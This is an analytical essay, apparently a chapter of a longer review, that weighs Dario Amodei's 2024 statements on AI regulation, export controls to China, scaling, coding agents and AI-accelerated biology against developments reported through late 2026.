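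Critics also accuse Anthropic of speeding up the race it warns about. Amodei gave them some evidence when he told Tangen that Anthropic's next model would "probably be the most intelligent and powerful model in the world", and that he hoped to release a better one every few months. When Klein raised the problem, Amodei replied that safety research needs large models, but agreed that Anthropic could still be caught in a bad dynamic.

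The 2026 prospectus strengthens the critics' case. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his reading, the prospectus also makes most measures to slow development depend on the whole industry. OpenAI and Google would certainly have competed without Anthropic, but a third strong company gives both more reason to hurry. Anthropic has probably sped up AI progress. It is much harder to judge whether its safety work makes up for that, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

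In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so dangerous and so expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

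The 2024 interviews support Anthropic's reply. Amodei did tell Klein that only very well-funded organisations would be able to build the largest models, but this was a prediction, and he expected many others to keep experimenting with small ones. Both companies have a financial interest in the argument. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors can't buy them.

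### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In June Amodei thought legislation should probably come last. Companies would first try out different safety policies, and a consensus would form around what worked. Once about 80% of companies followed it, a law could bind the other 20% and make sure everyone told the truth about what they did. He didn't think regulators were good at inventing new concepts.

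As evidence, he cited Anthropic's own policy. Within months of adopting it, the company ran into questions nobody had foreseen, such as when it could run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model. The company could amend the policy to address them. He said that if an outside body had written the rules and they were hard to change, they might have been a burden without making anyone safer, and people would then have dismissed catastrophic risk as nonsense.

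California was already considering a bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Amodei told Tangen that parts of the bill closely resembled Anthropic's policy, but he wondered whether the bill had come too early.

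In July Anthropic asked for the bill to be changed so that the state would punish companies mainly when their negligence led to a catastrophe. It also wanted a proposed new agency dropped. Lawmakers removed the agency, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and required "reasonable care" instead of a stricter standard. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, even though a small model used in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security.

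By November, Amodei was more worried about having no rule at all. He told Fridman that for some dangers, it wouldn't help if three companies out of five were safe, because a few careless companies could undo everyone else's caution. He also said the public couldn't trust companies to keep voluntary promises, and mentioned reports of companies failing to provide computing power they had promised for a particular purpose. He called for action in 2025 and said he would be worried if the year ended without any.

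Amodei still feared bad regulation, and thought that forcing companies to run pointless tests would permanently turn people against safety rules. He dismissed some objections to SB 1047 as "mostly nonsense", including the claim that it would drive companies out of California, since the bill applied to any company doing business there. But he praised Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, for studying how regulations grow beyond what was intended. Ball argued that the law should govern what people do with AI, much as it does with other general-purpose tools. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which is especially hard for those who publish a model's weights for anyone to modify. Ball also expected a new regulator to look for reasons to extend its powers.

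Anthropic's later experience supports both sides. Its danger thresholds proved hard to apply, so a detailed law passed in 2024 might well have locked in the wrong tests. But the company weakened its own promises under competitive pressure, which is what a binding rule is supposed to prevent. The best answer to both problems is probably a law that requires companies to disclose their plans and report accidents but leaves the tests open to revision.

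Only individual states acted in 2025, with California and New York taking roughly that approach. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

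The federal government began with voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise, but the accord still relies on the kind of pledge that Amodei told Fridman he didn't trust.

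Binding federal rules exist only as proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts go well beyond what Amodei wanted in June 2024, which was for the law to enforce what most companies were already doing.

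### China and the lead of democracies

Amodei treated international competition as a separate problem, because no government can regulate its rivals. He told Tangen he would like cooperation and restraint where possible, but expected every country to try to use AI for its military and intelligence services. He said "the idea of powerful AI plus autocracies terrifies me", and he wanted democracies to be ahead where cooperation failed.

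The main tool he favoured was export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He thought that if the American government acted well, it might keep China and Russia two or three years behind, though he said this was not much of a margin. He suggested to Tangen that democracies might pool their resources to build a few very large models. Some countries might still want their own, as France has its own nuclear weapons despite its alliances. He had told Klein that chips, data centres and electricity would run short within a few years, and that this would give democracies a chance to shape how the technology was governed.

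China has stayed much closer than he hoped. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap was already well short of two years by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had launched a few months earlier. That was before the United States loosened its controls in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

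One reason may be that it is cheaper to follow than to lead. Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Export controls can't do much about that, but they may have more effect on how many copies of a model a country can run and how much it can earn from them. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies haven't released, so the real American lead may be longer than three months.

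In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked this strategy in *The hopium wars* (October 2024). He argued that nobody was on course to learn how to control such systems in time, so whichever country won the race would lose control of what it had built. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies, for its own protection, and to develop AI as tools that people can control.

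Amodei can reply that a lead gives democracies time to make their systems safe, whereas a country that slows down alone gives the lead to someone else. That reply was stronger when he expected a lead of two or three years. A three-month lead is too short for the extra year or two of safety work he was calling for in 2026. Tegmark's alternative is also weak in one respect, because each government would have to believe that the other was enforcing its standards. But Amodei's own plan depends more on some agreement with China as the lead shrinks.

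## Lex Fridman, November 2024: scaling, timelines and the benefits of powerful AI

Companies were committing these sums because they expected larger models to keep improving. Amodei gave his fullest defence of that expectation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024. Fridman also questioned him about *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay he had published a month earlier on what such models could do for medicine and society.

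### Why scaling might continue

Amodei drew on physics to explain why it helps to increase network size, data and training time together. Some kinds of electrical noise fall off smoothly with frequency, and he guessed that the patterns in language are similar. A few are very common, such as noun-verb agreement, and a long tail of others are rarer, such as how a paragraph develops its theme. A tiny network learns only that a sentence needs a verb, while a slightly larger one writes sensible sentences but poor paragraphs. If the tail is smooth, each increase in size lets the network learn a few more of the rarer patterns.

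He called this "pure speculation" and relied more on experience. Critics had said that models could learn syntax but not meaning, and later that they could write a sentence but not a paragraph. By 2024 they were saying that data would run out or that models couldn't reason. Each time, according to Amodei, researchers had found a way round the problem or larger models had overcome it. He and his colleagues had also measured similar curves for images, video and mathematics.

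Another common objection is that a model can't be better than the text it learns from. Amodei had given Klein a counterexample in April. The base version of Claude 3 Opus could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9% accuracy, even though the internet is full of wrong sums, because the rule for addition is simpler than imitating everyone's mistakes. This is a good answer where there is a simple rule to find, but it is less reassuring about questions such as which drug will work.

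He thought the most likely obstacle was a shortage of data, since much online text is repetitive or written to please search engines. Models might generate their own data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go just by playing against itself, and newer "reasoning" models learn by working through problems step by step. But the rules of Go determine who won, and most work has no such clear test of success. Amodei also conceded that researchers might need a new network architecture, or that even a $100 billion cluster might be too small, in which case they would need more efficient methods. He added that models might stop improving for a reason nobody understands.

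Amodei admitted that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to go on. The record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a particular obstacle will stop progress, but it doesn't show how far scaling will go or when it will reach a given ability. His version of the record is also hard to refute because he can count an obstacle as overcome whether a larger model was enough or researchers needed a new method.

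Reasoning models are an example, because they depend on an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Early in 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning had been part of his hypothesis since 2017, and that the new stage was producing the same steady gains. Patel asked why a system that learned like a human would need special training to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people do and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it didn't matter.

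His bet has done well so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then beat that trend with a record 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). However, the index can't separate the effect of larger networks from that of new training methods.

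### Coding tests and agents

Amodei's most precise forecast was about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. He told Fridman that the best score had risen from about 3% to 50% in ten months and would probably reach 90% within another year. Part of that rise came from a change of test, because the 3% was on the original version and the 50% was on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks.

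In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about nine points too high. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the test had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) instead grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on it, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

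In April Amodei had told Klein that agents needed one to four more generations of models to work really well. He expected a new generation every four to eight months and estimated the wait at 3 to 24 months, although one to four generations at that pace would take 4 to 32 months. He thought agents needed more scale because their errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

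| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 95% | 21% | Practically zero |

This assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. An agent that is 95% accurate at each step but repairs half its mistakes finishes 30 steps 47% of the time instead of 21%. Repairs are easiest in programming, where the agent can run the code and see what breaks. Klein contrasted this with planning a birthday party for his son, where the agent gets no signal that it has chosen the wrong venue. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster.

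In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, released 19 months after the Klein interview, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Still, few people would say an agent works really well if it fails half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, 50% reliability at four hours means 99% reliability only on tasks of about three and a half minutes.

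Progress on other paid work came later. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%, with six of the 24 months in Amodei's forecast left. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So the April forecast was roughly right for code but too early for freelance work in general.

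### The compressed 21st century

Amodei told Fridman he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* because people who talk only about risks end up thinking only about risks. In the essay, he assumes that powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", exists and asks what it could achieve in the next 5 to 10 years.

He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. Cells take time to grow, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. In chaotic systems, even an enormous increase in computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits also slow change, and Amodei told Fridman that an AI that ignored them would not produce a good world.

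Amodei had more sympathy for economists who expect slow change. Computers had raised productivity less than people hoped, and he thought Tyler Cowen, an economist who had responded to the essay, expected radical change to take 50 or 100 years. Amodei's own customers were also slow to adopt AI. But he kept seeing a few enthusiasts inside a company or government persuade it to adopt AI once their colleagues began to fear that competitors would get ahead. He admitted that his own estimate of 5 or 10 years was "just an instinct".

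The essay's central idea is the "marginal returns to intelligence". More intelligence doesn't help where something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. Amodei thinks biology is short of talent. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Scientists knew in the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, part of their immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a million AI scientists could pursue them at once. He guesses that they would work at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

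CRISPR is a good example of an idea that lay unused, but one example can't show how many others there are. Some of the essay's predictions also go beyond the trends Amodei cites for them. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and that cutting them by 95% or more seems possible. At 2% a year, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. He also suggests that lifespans could double to 150 because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. As he acknowledges, that gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

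He is less confident about AI's benefits outside medicine. Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he doubts that AI can overcome corruption and weak institutions as easily as it can invent a drug. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it also helps governments with propaganda and surveillance.

### Clinical trials

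Klein had raised the main practical objection in April, that drug candidates have to be tested in mice, monkeys and people, and AI can't supply more human volunteers. Amodei suggested that AI might help recruit patients or simulate parts of a trial, but warned that he wasn't an expert and that his ideas might make no sense.

In June he estimated to Tangen that AI would be capable of major biological discoveries in two to three years, that the discoveries would come in five, and that regulatory approval would take another five, until about 2034. He said he was "pulling things out of my hat". In his October essay he gave similar dates, 2031 to 2036 if AI advances quickly, but he was now predicting most of a century's progress.

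Amodei gives a better answer to Klein in the essay, where he argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He told Fridman that a trial that now needs 5,000 people and a year to enrol them might need only 500 people and two months.

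The statistics partly support him. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a trial can be a tenth as large if the drug's effect is about 3.2 times as large. But small trials miss rare harms. If none of 500 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, makes the strongest criticism. Amodei had told Patel that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test drugs on a type of rat that predicts human results unusually well, and about 84% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases.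 Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Investors prefer diseases where trials produce results sooner.

One solution is to measure something that changes sooner than the disease, such as bone density. Teslo says it took 12 years to qualify that measure for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work and the approval process was slow. AI could find new measures, but it can't make companies share data. Teslo adds that AI needs more data from human trials before it can design drugs that are nearly certain to work.

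Amodei anticipates some of this in his essay. He writes that research on ageing needs reliable biological markers, and that AI could help to improve the trial system. He also admits that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know it yet. His argument is convincing for a drug that cures a fast-moving disease, but Teslo has the better case for ageing and other slow conditions, which are the subject of some of the essay's boldest promises.

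Experiments are slow well before the trial stage. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty points out that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment. Amodei answers that AI would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing faster methods. McCarty agrees that AI will help, but thinks researchers must first collect much better data.

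Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that AI will have the ideas at all. VentureBeat reports that he expects "a country of yes-men on servers". According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the hard part of science is asking the right question, and that models are very bad at it.

### Work, meaning and power

If AI did all this, people might wonder what was left for them to do. Amodei asked Fridman to imagine telling one of the discoverers of relativity that an alien had worked it out 20,000 years earlier. He didn't think this would make the achievement meaningless, since what matters is the process and the choices people make along the way. But that physicist learns about the alien only after doing the work, and it may be harder to spend ten years on a problem if you know from the start that a machine could solve it in a few hours. The essay makes the better argument that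 most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind.

He finds the economic problem harder. As long as AI does only 90% of a job, he expects the remaining 10% to expand and keep people employed. He predicted that programming would change fastest but that programmers would still have a large role for two to four years. By early 2026 AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he told Patel that this was a weak measure, a long way from doing 90% of an engineer's work. Eventually, he thinks, AI will be so cheap and capable that the current economic system will stop making sense. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution, and doesn't claim to know the rest.

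Abuse of power worried Amodei most, and he returned to it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to the 2024 essay. In it he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. The country might be hostile, terrorists might use it, or a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful one could cause mass unemployment or destabilise the world by changing it too quickly. Amodei rejects the theory that training inevitably makes AI seek power, because models turn out to be much messier than the theory assumes. But he thinks their unpredictability is itself dangerous.

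### How much of powerful AI has arrived

Fridman asked when powerful AI would come. Amodei said that models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate and were approaching that of a PhD, with each step taking about a year. He said that extending this trend gives "2026 or 2027". He called the extrapolation totally unscientific and thought a mild delay was most likely. He could still imagine powerful AI taking a hundred years, though he found that less and less plausible. He also predicted that people would quote the dates without the caveats.

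Amodei told Bloomberg around the same time that 2026 was the earliest date and not necessarily the most likely one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, was less cautious. He said the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in March 2025.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, so his earliest date had slipped by about a year. He told Patel he was 90% sure it would come within ten years. His remaining doubt was mostly about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, both of which are included in the essay's definition.

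| Part of the essay's definition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Met in parts of mathematics, unproven in most fields |
| Uses everything a remote worker can, with more skill than the best humans | Much of the access, not the skill |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Met for some software and mathematics, unreliable elsewhere |
| Controls laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | Possible with suitable equipment, not yet a general ability |
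| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed roughly met in 2024, no published count of copies |
| Copies work separately or together | Met with thousands, unproven with millions |

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis was among the most famous unsolved theorems, and the essay had given proving such theorems as an example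 of what powerful AI would do.

Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so the proof is weaker evidence that AI can do such work alone. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is better evidence. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), although mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method. Neither result counts against Wolf's point, because humans had posed both questions long before.

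Models fall furthest short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI in paid work. The definition requires AI to be more skilled than the best humans at anything a person can do remotely, and the leading model matches a professional on about two in five freelance projects. At the past year's pace of about three percentage points a month, that gap would not close until mid-2028, and the remaining projects may well be the hardest. The essay's 5 to 10 years for biology begin only when powerful AI exists, so by Amodei's definition they haven't started.
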